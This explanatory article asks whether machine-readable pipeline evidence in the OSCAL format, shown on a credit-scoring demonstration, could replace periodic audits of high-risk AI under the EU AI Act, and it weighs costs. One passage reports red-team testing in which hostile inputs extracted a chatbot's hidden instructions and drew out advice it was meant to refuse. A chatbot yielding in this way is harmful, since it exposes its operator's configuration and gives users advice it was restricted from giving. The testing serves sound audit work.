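# Can automatically generated compliance evidence replace periodic audits of AI systems?

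## What a periodic audit does, and what replacing it would mean

An audit of an AI system examines whether the system and the organisation behind it meet requirements set beforehand. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) defines auditing as a structured process for assessing present or past behaviour against principles, regulations and norms. The auditor works from compliance evidence, meaning records such as test results or descriptions of training data that a company offers to show it meets a requirement. In a periodic audit, the auditor gathers this evidence at set intervals, largely by hand, and judges it.

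Software can now produce much of the same evidence automatically. An AI system is built by a pipeline, a chain of software steps that prepares data and then trains, tests and deploys the system. As it runs, the pipeline can record which data went in, how the finished model scored and whether the scores met set limits. Some researchers argue that this evidence is cheaper and more current than what people collect for a periodic audit, and that regulators could read it by computer. A stronger claim is that it could replace periodic audits altogether.

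Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, start from a European bank that uses a model to score loan applicants. To show how the compliance records would look, they trained a simple statistical classifier on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit records, with 20 facts about each borrower. The classifier sorts borrowers into good and bad credit risks, and it was correct in 79.5% of cases.

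### What the AI Act asks of the bank

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes its heaviest duties short of a ban on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is the company or body that develops an AI system and places it on the market, or puts it into service, under its own name. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both a provider and a deployer, the Act's word for whoever uses the system.

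*Article 6*, as the European Commission publishes it, gives two grounds for classifying an AI system as high-risk. The first applies when the system is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act and needs an outside assessment before sale, as some medical devices do. The second applies to sensitive uses, which Annex III lists under eight headings, from biometrics to the administration of justice. Under essential services, the text reproduced in *AI Act Documents* includes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons" (individuals) but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The list therefore covers the bank's model for household loans but not its fraud filter. A provider can sometimes avoid the high-risk classification by showing that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs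 only a narrow procedural task. This exemption is not available for systems that profile people, which include models that rate loan applicants on their personal circumstances.

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself. The table condenses the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's guide *High-risk AI systems* and the legal texts in the European Commission's *Article 9*, *Article 10*, *Article 12* and *Article 15*.

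| Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify, test for and reduce risks throughout the system's life |
| 10, data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and examine them for bias |
| 11, documentation | Set down before release how the system meets the requirements |
| 12, record-keeping | Build the system so that it can log events automatically |
| 13, transparency | Supply instructions for use and make the output interpretable |
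| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 15, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and declare the accuracy figures |

Article 12 already requires automatic records, but mainly of what the system does in use. Pipeline evidence goes back to the data and the training run. Before release, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the requirements. The provider assesses some systems alone, and a notified body assesses the others. A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU state has designated for this work.

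As of December 2026, Articles 9 to 15 do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Papers written before the change give the old date, as Cilla Ugarte and colleagues did in April 2026 when they gave August 2026.

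The legislators blamed the delay partly on late technical standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard whose followers are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Without one, a provider has to work out alone what "appropriate" accuracy means. By October 2026, one such standard for high-risk systems had been published, on quality management, and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month. If the bank puts its model into service before 2 December 2027, the duties will apply to it only once its design changes significantly.

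### The five steps of an audit

An audit begins with the criteria. Mökander and colleagues say an organisation needs to know at this point what exactly is being evaluated, by which metrics, and who is responsible for what. The bank's auditor, for example, might examine the model alone or together with the loan officers who act on its scores. The metrics also need limits. Under the European Commission's text of Article 9, providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but the article gives no figures, so somebody has to choose them. In the credit-scoring demonstration, the accuracy limit is 0.70, so the model must classify at least 70% of cases correctly. A requirement in this checkable form is called a control.

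Next the auditor gathers evidence. At the bank, the auditor asks for the test results, the description of the data and the register of risks, and talks to the people who built the model. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a proposal to automate this work, describes current practice as a team of lawyers and engineers going through Articles 8 to 15 by hand. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues complain that such teams mostly receive slide decks and hand-written reports with no connection to the code that trains the model, and that the evidence is "six months old" when the auditor asks for it. They give no measurement to support that figure, so it is best read as an illustration.

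The third step, comparing the evidence with the criteria, can be trivial. The model scored 79.5% and the minimum is 70%, so it passes. The comparison is harder when a criterion is stated in words, such as a requirement that a loan officer be able to interpret the output appropriately.

The fourth step is to judge whether the results amount to compliance, which takes more than checking the arithmetic. In the public dataset, 700 of the 1,000 borrowers count as good risks, so a program that labelled every applicant a good risk, without reading any applications, would be right 70% of the time and meet the accuracy limit. The model does better than that, but the limit is very easy to meet. A competent auditor would ask who chose it and why. They would also ask whether records that a university repository published in 1994 resemble the people who apply for loans today, since the data must be "sufficiently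 representative". Article 9 also requires that the risk left over after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable", and measurements can settle that only after someone has decided how much risk is too much.

The last step of an audit is follow-up, in which the auditor reports the findings, the company corrects what is wrong, and someone checks the correction. In the demonstration, the training data failed a control on differences between age groups, and the software automatically opened an item for repair. The item stayed open because the developers' correction dealt only with gender. A person still had to fix the problem or decide that the model could not go to market until it was fixed.

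### Periodic, ex-post, machine-readable

A periodic audit takes place on a fixed schedule. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which Mökander and colleagues analysed, required notified bodies to carry out "periodic audits" to make sure that a provider kept up its quality management system. A fixed schedule has the weakness that no outsider has to check on the provider between audits, but the advantage that an auditor comes even when nothing seems to be wrong.

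"Ex-post" means after the fact, which for compliance evidence usually means after the training run. If the bank trains its model in March and an auditor arrives in September, staff have to reconstruct which version of the data they used and which tests they ran. Evidence can be ex-post in this sense even if the assessment takes place before the system reaches the market. An audit can also be ex-post without being periodic, as when an authority investigates a complaint.

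Evidence is machine-readable when a program can pick out the facts without a person interpreting prose. A PDF with the sentence "the model performed well in testing" is electronic, but a computer can do little with it. The accuracy result from the credit-scoring demonstration, cut down to its core, would look like this:

```
control: accuracy     required: at least 0.70
measured: 0.795       result: pass
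```

A regulator's software could read thousands of such entries, repeat the comparison and list the failures. The actual records use OSCAL, a US standard format for controls and the results of checking them, and hold much more detail. But the format doesn't guarantee that the content is accurate, because an employee could type 0.795 into the file by hand and the entry would look the same.

EU law has begun to use the term as well. Under the 2026 amendment, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation about an AI system in a "machine-readable format" from the market surveillance authority, the public authority that checks products already on the market. This rule covers how documentation is shared and does not require any authority to accept a computed "pass" as proof of compliance.

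### What "replace" can mean

Automatically generated evidence could replace an audit's manual evidence collection, its fixed schedule or the auditor's independent judgement. Much of the disagreement about replacing audits comes from failing to distinguish between these.

Replacing the evidence gathering means that the pipeline records the data version, test scores and limits at the time of training, and the auditor opens a file instead of spending a week on requests and interviews. Replacing the fixed audit dates means that checks run after every retraining, or every night, and the auditor steps in when one fails. Replacing the auditor's judgement means that a system counts as compliant if every control passes, and no outsider examines whether the controls were the right ones.

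A person can consistently want the first of these changes and reject the last. An auditor who is tired of chasing the bank's engineers for spreadsheets might gladly accept the pipeline's file, then see that the accuracy limit is 0.70, notice that a program with no knowledge of the applicants could reach it, and decline to sign. The automatic record would help the auditor find the problem faster, but the auditor would still have to recognize it as a problem. Companies gave up paper ledgers decades ago and still hire outside accountants for much the same reason.

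Independent judgement can also be missing without automation, as when a provider assesses its own system from hand-written documents. Mökander and colleagues raised this concern in 2021, before pipeline evidence was much discussed in connection with the Act, and called for stronger safeguards around assessments that rest on a provider's internal checks.

Advocates of automation differ in how much they propose to replace. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues focus on gathering evidence. They write that notified bodies could read the results by program once regulators recognise the format, and they leave that recognition to policymakers. *Governance-as-Code* goes further and claims that its software "reproduces a manual expert audit's findings at a fraction of the labor" in two company deployments. Producing findings takes comparison and judgement, so this claim covers more than gathering evidence.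 Even if the claim is true, it shows agreement only in those two deployments, where people had already turned the requirements into controls, and it doesn't settle who should decide when the software and the experts disagree.

### The argument in five premises

The case for replacing periodic audits in the full sense, judgement included, rests on five premises:

1. Pipeline evidence is cheaper than evidence that people collect for an audit.
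2. A passed check shows that the system complies with the requirement behind the check.
3. The record is authentic and complete.
4. Frequent checks catch what dated audits miss.
5. An independent body can lawfully rely on the result.

The motive for replacing periodic audits is an expected saving. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues describe a shift from "a recurring audit cost to an amortized pipeline cost", in which the bank pays once to build the checks and spreads the expense over every later run. Their lead author founded the company that develops the software in their demonstration, which is a reason to look for cost figures from other sources. The saving would shrink if the bank had to rewrite its controls every time the model or the law changed.

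Auditors can't use evidence they can't trust, so even the modest proposal, to replace only the gathering of evidence, requires the record to be authentic and complete. A record can be authentic but incomplete. If the bank trained its model twenty times and kept only the record of the one run that passed, every line in the file would be true, but the file would still mislead. Replacing the audit dates also requires the premise about frequency, and the value of frequent checks depends largely on what the software tests. A nightly test on the same 1,000 old records will return 0.795 every night, however much the bank's applicants have since changed. Such a change after an assessment is called drift, and it is the main thing a yearly audit is likely to find late.

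Replacing the judgement depends most on the premise that a passed check shows compliance. The accuracy limit of 0.70 already gives reason for caution, because the bank learned very little from a genuine pass. The premise of lawful reliance differs from the others because better engineering cannot make it true. Even if the bank produced a cheap, complete and well-chosen set of records, an assessor with a legal duty to examine the system in person would still have to do so.

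## How a pipeline produces compliance evidence

The software that Cilla Ugarte and colleagues ran on the credit data has three layers. The policy layer holds the requirements in machine-readable files. The evidence layer records what happens while the developers' code trains the model. The enforcement layer measures the data and the model, compares each measurement with its limit and records the result. The lead author's company, Venturalítica, publishes the software as a free, open-source package that developers add to their own code.

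The reasoning behind such tools is that manual work can't keep up. Marino and Lane argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) that AI systems will realistically comply with regulation only through algorithms that run throughout a system's life and steer it towards compliance as conditions change. They add that researchers had not yet specified how these algorithms should behave or how to measure their performance. Venturalítica's software does less than Marino and Lane describe. It measures and records, and it can stop a training run, but people have to make the repairs.

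### Writing a requirement as a control

The process starts with a compliance officer. In Venturalítica's *Level 1*, a tutorial built on the credit-scoring example, the officer worries that the model might discriminate against elderly applicants, and requires a ratio between age groups to stay above 0.5. An engineer turns this into a control, which in shortened form looks like this:

```
control: credit-age-disparate
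metric:  disparate impact, by age
limit:   greater than 0.50
```

Disparate impact is the rate of favourable outcomes in the group that does worst, divided by the rate in the group that does best. A result of 1 means the groups do equally well. If the rates were 20% and 70%, the result would be 0.286. The control contains only the metric's name. The calculation is in the software's library of 104 metrics, and the engineer separately specifies which column of the data holds the borrowers' ages.

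A control can also have a plain-language description, but the software does not test it. In the same run, another control's description requires the smaller class of borrowers to make up at least 20% of the dataset. The software measured 0.429 and passed the dataset, but that figure is the ratio of the 300 bad risks to the 700 good ones. Bad risks make up 30% of the 1,000 borrowers. A dataset with 17% bad risks would pass this check but break the rule as written. The German data passes either way, but an auditor who read only the description would be wrong about what the software had tested.

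### The OSCAL documents

The controls are written in OSCAL, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed for cybersecurity. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues describe six types of OSCAL document.

| Document | What it holds | Example for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Catalog | A library of controls | Controls for the whole AI Act |
| Profile | The controls chosen for one context | Those that matter for credit scoring |
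| Component definition | How one part of a system meets certain controls | How the logging software keeps records |
| Assessment plan | What to test, when and against which criteria | The age control and its limit |
| Assessment results | The outcome of the tests | 0.286, not satisfied |
| Plan of action and milestones | Repairs that failed controls require | An open item on age |

NIST's *Layers and Models* now lists eight models. The additions are the system security plan, which describes how a whole system meets its controls, and the control mapping, which links related controls in different rulebooks. A mapping could save the bank some work, because the AI Act and the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 both cover data quality but in different terms.

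Under NIST's rules, every control must originate in a catalog, and a profile must select it before an assessment can use it. An outsider can then trace a failed test back to the published requirement. The sample files in Venturalítica's *Policy Authoring Guide* instead define their controls directly in the assessment plan. This is easier for an engineer, but an auditor who traced such a control would reach a file that the bank wrote itself.

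Cilla Ugarte and colleagues checked their results documents against NIST's schema, a formal template of the fields a document must contain. This check covers only the documents' structure.

### What the 16 added properties do

OSCAL lets authors attach labelled values, called properties, to a control. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues propose 16 new properties for AI. The software can run a test with just three of them, the metric, the comparison and the threshold. Most of the others either help a person understand the test or specify what the software should do with the result.

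The threshold justification property gives the source of the number. In the paper's sample control on gender, it cites a 1978 US rule on hiring. Other properties record how much remaining risk the company accepts and whom it consulted, which addresses the Article 9 requirement that somebody judge the remaining risk acceptable. The age control has none of these properties, either in the tutorial or in Cilla's walk-through of the same run in *The EU AI Act is an infrastructure problem, not a legal one*. An auditor would have to ask the compliance officer why the limit is 0.50.

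The lifecycle phase determines when a check applies: during training, at validation, in live use or after an incident. A single control can cover several phases, so the bank could test for age differences in its training data and again among real applicants. The enforcement mode determines what happens when a check fails. "Monitor" only logs the failure, "warn" sends an alert and lets the code continue, and "block" stops the run.

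Another property links the control to an entry in the company's risk register, and others link that entry to the planned remedy and the policy behind it. When the age control fails, a reader can follow the links to the officer's original worry about elderly applicants. The format also records whether the evaluation method is automated, manual or a mixture. It can therefore include checks that only a person can make, such as whether loan officers understand the scores, although the credit-scoring run used none.

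Other OSCAL programs ignore properties they don't recognise. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues consider this an advantage, because older tools can still open the files. But another company's tool could open the bank's file, ignore the word "block" and let the training continue.

### Recording the training run

To collect evidence, the developer wraps the training code in a monitor, which records while the code runs. The monitor turns on seven recorders, called probes, which Venturalítica's *Probes Reference* describes. A separate command inside the monitor runs the controls.

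| Probe | What it records |
|---|---|
| Trace | The script, the functions it calls, the time and whether it finished without an error |
| Artifact | Hashes of input files, such as data, and output files, such as the model |
| Bill of materials | The software packages in use and their versions |
| Integrity | The operating system, the Python version and the working folder |
| Hardware | The number of processors and the peak memory use |
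| Carbon | Estimated emissions |
| Handshake | Whether the script ran any controls at all |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file. The method used here, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single borrower's age gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. If the bank hands over its training data a year later, the auditor can check whether it is the same file by recalculating the hash and comparing it with the recorded one.

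A matching hash doesn't show where the data came from or whether they are accurate or representative. It also can't restore a file that the bank has deleted, and it reflects only the data that were hashed. Venturalítica claims that its integrity probe would detect a swapped dataset, but the company describes the probe as hashing only the operating system, the Python version and the working folder. Replacing the contents of a data file in that folder would not change the hash. Detecting the swap requires the artifact probe, and the developer has to specify which files it tracks.

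Several default settings also allow gaps. If a probe fails, it fails silently to avoid interrupting training. According to Venturalítica's *API Reference*, the engine skips a control when it can't find the metric, unless the developer turns on strict mode, which raises an error instead. Strict mode is on by default in automated build systems, where companies usually prepare software for release. The engine also accepts figures calculated elsewhere and compares them with the threshold without processing the underlying data.

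A different design makes missing evidence easier to notice. *Operationally Audit-Ready Dual-Flow Compliance Pipelines for Conformance Matrices* (2026) proposes a second pipeline that runs alongside the technical one and marks each control as pass, fail or incomplete. A model can move to the next stage, such as from testing to live use, only if there is sufficient evidence. The paper supports the proposal with an illustrative example, not a trial in a company.

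### The age control, from measurement to repair

Before training, the engine calculated the age ratio from the 1,000 credit records. The ratio was 0.286, and the control required more than 0.50. The engine stored the measurement as an observation and added a finding that the control was not satisfied. It then created a risk entry with the metric, the measured value, the threshold and the comparison, and opened a repair item linked to that entry. None of these steps required a person to notice the failure or decide to report it.

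The developers went on to train the model. If the control had been set to "block", the software would have raised an error and the script would have stopped, leaving no model to test for accuracy. The developers would have had to change the data, the control or the setting to continue. Venturalítica's instructions differ on how to set up blocking. Its policy guide lists no enforcement mode among a control's properties, while its *Compliance by Design* ties blocking to the severity property. A bank that wanted to rely on blocking would do well to test it first with a control that is sure to fail.

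Blocking also gives developers under time pressure a reason to change the threshold. The tutorial warns them not to lower it to 0.3 just to get a pass, although 0.286 would still fail at that threshold. Because the control files are under version control with the code, an auditor with access to the project's history could find such an edit. The result can also depend on which version of the controls is used. Venturalítica's package page shows the demonstration command for the same dataset passing all three controls, while the tutorial shows it failing on age. The most likely explanation is that the controls changed between the two.

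The 0.286 is harder to interpret. Cilla describes it as a 71.4% gap between the approval rates of younger and older applicants, but the dataset classifies past borrowers as good or bad risks and does not record which applications a bank approved. The control also does not define "younger" and "older". Its description in the tutorial refers to "raw age", and the code points to a column of ages in years. The ratio might compare broad age bands, or single years of age with only a few borrowers in each, where chance alone could produce a large gap. The engine can break a result down by group, as it did for women and men in this run, and an auditor would need that breakdown for age before deciding how serious the failure was.

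### What the bank can hand over

At the end of the run, the software leaves a folder of files on the developer's computer. For the credit-scoring model, this evidence bundle holds:

- the assessment results, with three findings and one risk from before training and two findings and no risks from after it
- the plan of action, with the open item on age
- a trace of the training script
- hashes of the data files for training and testing
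- a bill of materials that lists the machine-learning library scikit-learn, version 1.3.0, and 12 packages it depends on
- the hardware used (four processors and 2.1 gigabytes of memory at peak) and the estimated emissions of two grams of carbon dioxide

An auditor could use the bundle to rebuild the software environment, confirm that the data are the same and rerun the tests. Doing this from a slide deck would take much longer.

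The AI Act also requires explanations in prose. *Simplifying software compliance* (Sovrano, Hine and colleagues, 2025) lists design choices, the logic of the algorithm and measures against risk among the things a provider must document. A probe can record that the script uses a certain library but not why the developers chose it. Venturalítica's *Migrating to v0.6.0* describes a version, released after the paper, in which a language model drafts these narrative sections. The software still copies the performance figures and repair items directly from the recorded results. An auditor should distinguish the drafted text from the copied results, because a language model can write a plausible reason for a design choice that nobody made.

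### The medical-imaging run

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also tried the software on a model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in whole-body CT scans. They downloaded the finished model, as a hospital might, instead of training it. The controls covered how much the model's outlines overlap with the correct ones, how much of each structure it finds and how well it excludes everything else, with separate results by patients' age and gender. The run produced 37 evaluation rows and a bill of materials listing the main imaging library and 47 other packages.

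This shows that the same tool can record two very different kinds of pipeline. It provides little evidence of how well the imaging model works, since the paper gives neither the scores nor the limits. The record also starts only when the model is downloaded. A hash can identify the model file, but the hospital would have to get any evidence about the training data from the model's developer. The paper places the system under Annex III of the AI Act, although AI in medical devices normally counts as high-risk through the product-safety laws in Annex I.

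### What the authors claim and what they leave out

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues expect the format to allow conformity assessment on a larger scale once regulators recognise it in sector guidance or in a notified body's procedures. A viewer could also turn the files into a risk register that shows which controls failed and which groups the failures affect.

Their software covers the period before release. Monitoring a system in use and reporting serious incidents would need a separate program that reads the same controls, and they call that program "hypothetical". They have not tested the software on language models or recommender systems. They also leave out the organisational duties in Articles 16 and 17, such as running a quality management system. The bank could therefore use the bundle as evidence about its model but would need other evidence about its staff and procedures.

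Venturalítica plans a paid cloud service on top of the free software. Its founder is one of the authors, and the others work at a university in Madrid and declare no competing interests. The code is open, so outsiders can repeat the credit-scoring run. But the method's developers produced both demonstrations, and neither involved a notified body or a working bank.

### Why a common format matters

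Developers were documenting models in a standard way long before this. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. FactSheets, proposed the same year, are modelled on the declarations of conformity that suppliers issue for other products. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues object that such documents are static and are not linked to a particular training run. If the bank retrains its model and accuracy drops from 79.5% to 74%, the card stays the same until somebody edits it. But a card is much easier to read than an OSCAL file, and it can include a warning to loan officers not to use the model for business loans. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues accept that the public would need a readable version of their records as well.

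Commercial compliance platforms are closer to pipeline evidence. In *AI governance that runs on a schedule*, Modulos advertises a service that links controls to several rulebooks, collects evidence and runs tests on live systems at set times. Such platforms also offer approval procedures and dashboards, which Venturalítica's free package doesn't try to match. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues object that each platform stores evidence in its own format, so a company can't easily move it elsewhere.

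For the bank, this is mostly an inconvenience when it changes supplier. It matters more to a notified body that assesses credit models from forty banks. If the banks use ten platforms, the assessor must learn ten export formats or ask for PDFs. With a common format, one program can read all forty files. Iorga and Nguyen (2025), in *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL*, compare OSCAL to the standard shipping container, which spared ports from handling every shipment differently. They work at NIST, which owns OSCAL, and their examples come mainly from cybersecurity, where the best-known user is the US government's cloud security programme.

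The forty files would still not be fully comparable, because OSCAL leaves the definition of each metric to the bank's software. One bank might calculate disparate impact for two age bands and another for five, and both would report a single number under the same name. The assessor would need the banks to agree on metric definitions as well as a file format. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues suggest that European standards bodies could publish controls in executable form alongside the written text, which would be one way to supply those definitions.

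## Whether pipeline evidence lowers the cost of audits

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues expect savings because the bank pays for the setup once and spreads that cost over many runs. Whether the bank saves money overall depends on how often it is audited.

Suppose the bank has n audits a year, each of which takes H hours by hand, or R hours when the pipeline supplies the records. R is not zero, because people still have to review the results. The setup takes S hours and lasts Y years, and keeping the controls up to date takes U hours a year. The pipeline saves time if

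```
n × (H − R)  >  U + S / Y
```

The left side is the hours saved in a year, and the right side is the hours spent. The formula assumes that both methods find the same problems. A pipeline that missed half of those problems would leave less to review, so R would be low and the pipeline would seem efficient.

### Eighteen hours against 72

The most useful figures for H and R come from *Governance-as-Code*. In it, Rudrendu Kumar Paul and Sourav Nandy turned the AI Act's requirements into 43 automated checks and ran them on two systems that companies already used. One is a chatbot that gives advice in a regulated field, answers 12,000 queries a day, and counts as high-risk under the same heading as credit scoring. The other writes about 3,500 pieces of marketing text a day and falls under lighter rules. For comparison, a team of lawyers and engineers audited both systems by hand.

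The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours and confirmed eight problems. The automated checks led to the same eight in 18 hours, a saving of 75%. Both methods found the same four problems in the marketing system, but Paul and Nandy give no hours for it, so the 75% figure is based on the chatbot alone.

Four of the eight findings give an idea of the work involved:

- The chatbot's answers vary by chance, to a degree that depends on a setting called temperature. The system did not log this setting for each request. If two customers asked the same question and got contradictory advice, the records would not help anyone find out why.
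- The developers had adapted the model with 42,000 examples from experts. A third of these came from a contractor with no documented quality process.
- Nobody had tested the chatbot against attacks. When the software sent it 200 hostile inputs, 23% of them extracted its hidden instructions and 8% drew out advice that it was supposed to refuse.
- The risk register listed 14 risks, but none covered the chatbot's ability to reason through regulatory questions in several steps, which it had gained from the extra training.

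A program can spot a missing log entry in seconds, but deciding whether a new ability belongs in the risk register is harder. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing failures that the software had flagged, so better evidence collection could save at most four more hours unless it also made the review faster.

### What the comparison leaves out

Paul and Nandy do not report how long it took to write the 43 checks and connect them to the two systems. The 18 hours cover only the use of the finished pipeline, so the comparison gives values for H and R but not for S or U.

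The paper also does not report whether the two reviews were blind to each other. A developer who has read the auditors' list of eight problems can easily write checks that find all eight. A fair test would finalize the checks first, then give the system to auditors who had not seen the results. The paper counts only confirmed problems, so it does not show how many false alarms the reviewers had to dismiss. A new set of checks might raise dozens, and each one takes up a reviewer's time.

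The developers acknowledge that the "failures" depend on their own reading of the Act. If the manual team shared that reading, the matching results show that people and software applied it consistently. A regulator might still read the Act differently.

The 72-hour figure may also overstate how much time the pipeline would save in later audits. The company already audited the chatbot by hand every quarter, and the paper does not explain how eight problems remained after those audits. Perhaps the quarterly audits were narrower, and the 72 hours were for a first full review under the AI Act. If so, the next full review would probably take less time because the auditors would already know the system, and the pipeline would save less.

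Even so, the comparison is better than some others because it reports working hours for both methods. *Agile V* (2026) describes a framework for developing software with AI and producing the audit documents along the way. The paper puts the cost of a development cycle at about $600 instead of $15,600. The lower figure comes from two observed cycles, each with four hours of human review. The higher one comes from COCOMO II, a formula for estimating the cost of software projects, and nobody did the work by hand for comparison. The calculation also leaves out the 8 to 16 hours that a team needs to learn the framework.

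### How many audits make it worthwhile

If the pipeline cuts the work on each audit from 72 hours to 18, it saves 54 hours per audit. Nobody has published real figures for the work the pipeline itself requires, so the ones here are invented: 400 hours of setup, three years of use and 60 hours of upkeep a year. With setup spread over the three years, the pipeline takes 60 + 400/3, or about 193 hours a year.

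| Audits a year | Hours saved | Hours spent on the pipeline | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 193 | 139 lost |
| 2 | 108 | 193 | 85 lost |
| 4 | 216 | 193 | 23 gained |
| 12 | 648 | 193 | 455 gained |

With one audit a year, the pipeline would take more time than it saves even if setup took none, because upkeep alone takes more than 54 hours. With quarterly audits it saves a little time, but that saving disappears if setup takes 468 hours instead of 400, or if a routine manual audit takes 66 hours instead of 72.

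Few banks would pay for twelve manual audits a year, so the comparison in the last row applies to few of them. Suppose the bank now has one manual audit a year, which takes 72 hours. If it builds the pipeline and reviews the results every month, it will spend 193 hours on the pipeline and 216 on reviews, 409 in all. It gets much more checking for each hour of work, but spends more hours on compliance overall. The pipeline could therefore suit a company that wants to check more often, but not one that wants to spend less.

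### The claim of 40 to 70%

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues make a broader claim in their paper. Just after describing how the US government's cloud security programme adopted OSCAL, they write that "RegTech adoption reduced compliance costs by 40–70%". RegTech, or regulatory technology, is software that helps companies comply with regulation, and much of it serves banks and insurers.

*Regulatory Technology and Supervisory Technology* (Kshetri, 2023), a twelve-page article in the magazine *Computer* on the current state of such software and the barriers to its use, is the only source cited for the range of savings. The paper that cites it does not say which companies saved the money, which costs fell, or whether anyone measured those costs before and after. The article appeared more than a year before the AI Act became law, so the range cannot describe savings under the Act. There is also no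 sign that OSCAL produced the savings, although the order of the citing paper's sentences could give that impression.

Good data are scarce even in finance, where compliance software is most established. *The regulation of RegTech and SupTech in finance*, a comparison of EU and UK policy, describes the sources of empirical data as "relatively restricted" and notes that figures on adoption are only gradually appearing. This evidence is too weak for a bank to budget for a 40% saving.

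### What compliance is expected to cost

Official estimates of the AI Act's costs give a better idea of how much could be saved. The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives fairly low figures. A provider would pay €6,000 to €7,000 once for each AI application to meet the requirements, and another €3,000 to €7,500 if an outside body verifies compliance. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats the original estimate for all high-risk systems combined, which is €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification.

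These totals assume that harmonised standards exist. Without them, Commission staff expect costs to rise by 34%, based on a survey of companies. But 40% of the respondents gave no figure, and the average is 34% only if they are counted as expecting no increase. If they are left out, it is about 57%. Missing standards also make a pipeline more expensive, because engineers have to write controls now and revise them when the standards arrive. Changing a numerical threshold such as 0.70 only requires a change of configuration, as Paul and Nandy point out, but a standard that prescribed a different way to measure bias could require new code and new test data.

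The Commission based its estimates on *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), whose own figure was much higher, at €29,277 a year for a typical system. They listed the tasks for each requirement, estimated the minutes each task would take and priced the time at €32 an hour. This came to 343 hours, or €10,977. Extra staff, security tests and purchased data made up the rest. The estimate covers everything the law requires, including work that a careful company would do anyway.

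Only 37 of the 343 hours are for documents and record-keeping. If a pipeline eliminated all of them, the provider would save about €1,200 a year. The pipeline could also save some of the 165 hours for data quality, accuracy and robustness, since it runs some of the tests in those areas itself. The largest single item, at 113 hours, is information for users, such as instructions and answers to their questions, and most of that work is writing.

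Renda and colleagues also estimated the cost of the conformity assessment for a company with 100 employees and one product that a notified body has to assess. If the company has no quality management system (a documented set of procedures for developing and checking its products), it would pay between €193,000 and €330,050 at the start and €71,400 a year after that. These figures are based on two interviews with one specialist in medical software at Philips. Six of the eleven people who responded at a workshop considered them the most realistic.

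The annual audit accounts for at most €9,000 of the €71,400, enough for two auditors to visit for two days. The other €62,400 is the salary of a full-time employee who maintains the quality management system. Abolishing the audit would save about an eighth of the yearly bill. Pipeline evidence could not save even that much, because the audit examines the quality management system, and both Cilla Ugarte and colleagues and Paul and Nandy leave that system out of their software. Pipeline evidence is more likely to save money on the product's technical documentation, which costs €10,000 to €30,000 to prepare and includes test results that a pipeline can record.

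### Why the published estimates differ so much

The largest disagreement is over the quality management system. Commission staff, quoted in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), said they had left it out of the Commission's assessment because most companies that make AI systems already have one. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, therefore warn readers to treat the assessment and the study behind it as separate sources.

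The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS's reply, *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), points out that the think tank reached this total by applying the costs of high-risk systems to all spending on AI. CEPS, the research institute that led the study of the Act's costs, had assumed that about 10% of systems would be high-risk. The reply adds that a company pays the full price of a quality management system only if it has none, and pays less for each later product.

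Industry groups still use the high figures. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) gives an initial cost of €319,000 for a small or medium-sized company, which it attributes to the Commission, plus up to €150,000 a year. The €319,000 figure matches the top of the range that Renda and colleagues calculated for a company with 50 employees and no quality management system, and it already includes the first year's upkeep. A second estimate, of €600,000, adds compliance staff, outside certification and managers' time.

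A bank is likely to be near the low end of the cost range, since it already has compliance staff and formal procedures. The setup cost of a pipeline also depends on what a company already has. A company whose software team automatically tests every change can add compliance checks to those tests, while a company that trains its models on one analyst's laptop has to build the automated testing first.

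### Who pays for the assessors' tools

To use pipeline evidence, notified bodies would also need to invest in software that reads the files, staff who understand the metrics and computers to repeat some of the tests. Renda and colleagues heard from experts that even under the EU's medical device rules, notified bodies seldom examined software products directly, because they lacked the expertise and could face legal consequences if they missed a harmful defect.

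Providers would pay for notified bodies' new tools through assessment fees, and would probably pass some of the cost on to their customers. How much each provider pays depends on the number of assessments. For example, if a notified body spent a hypothetical €120,000 on software and training, this would add €3,000 to the cost of each assessment if it were spread over 40 assessments, as much as the cheapest document review in the study, or €300 if it were spread over 400.

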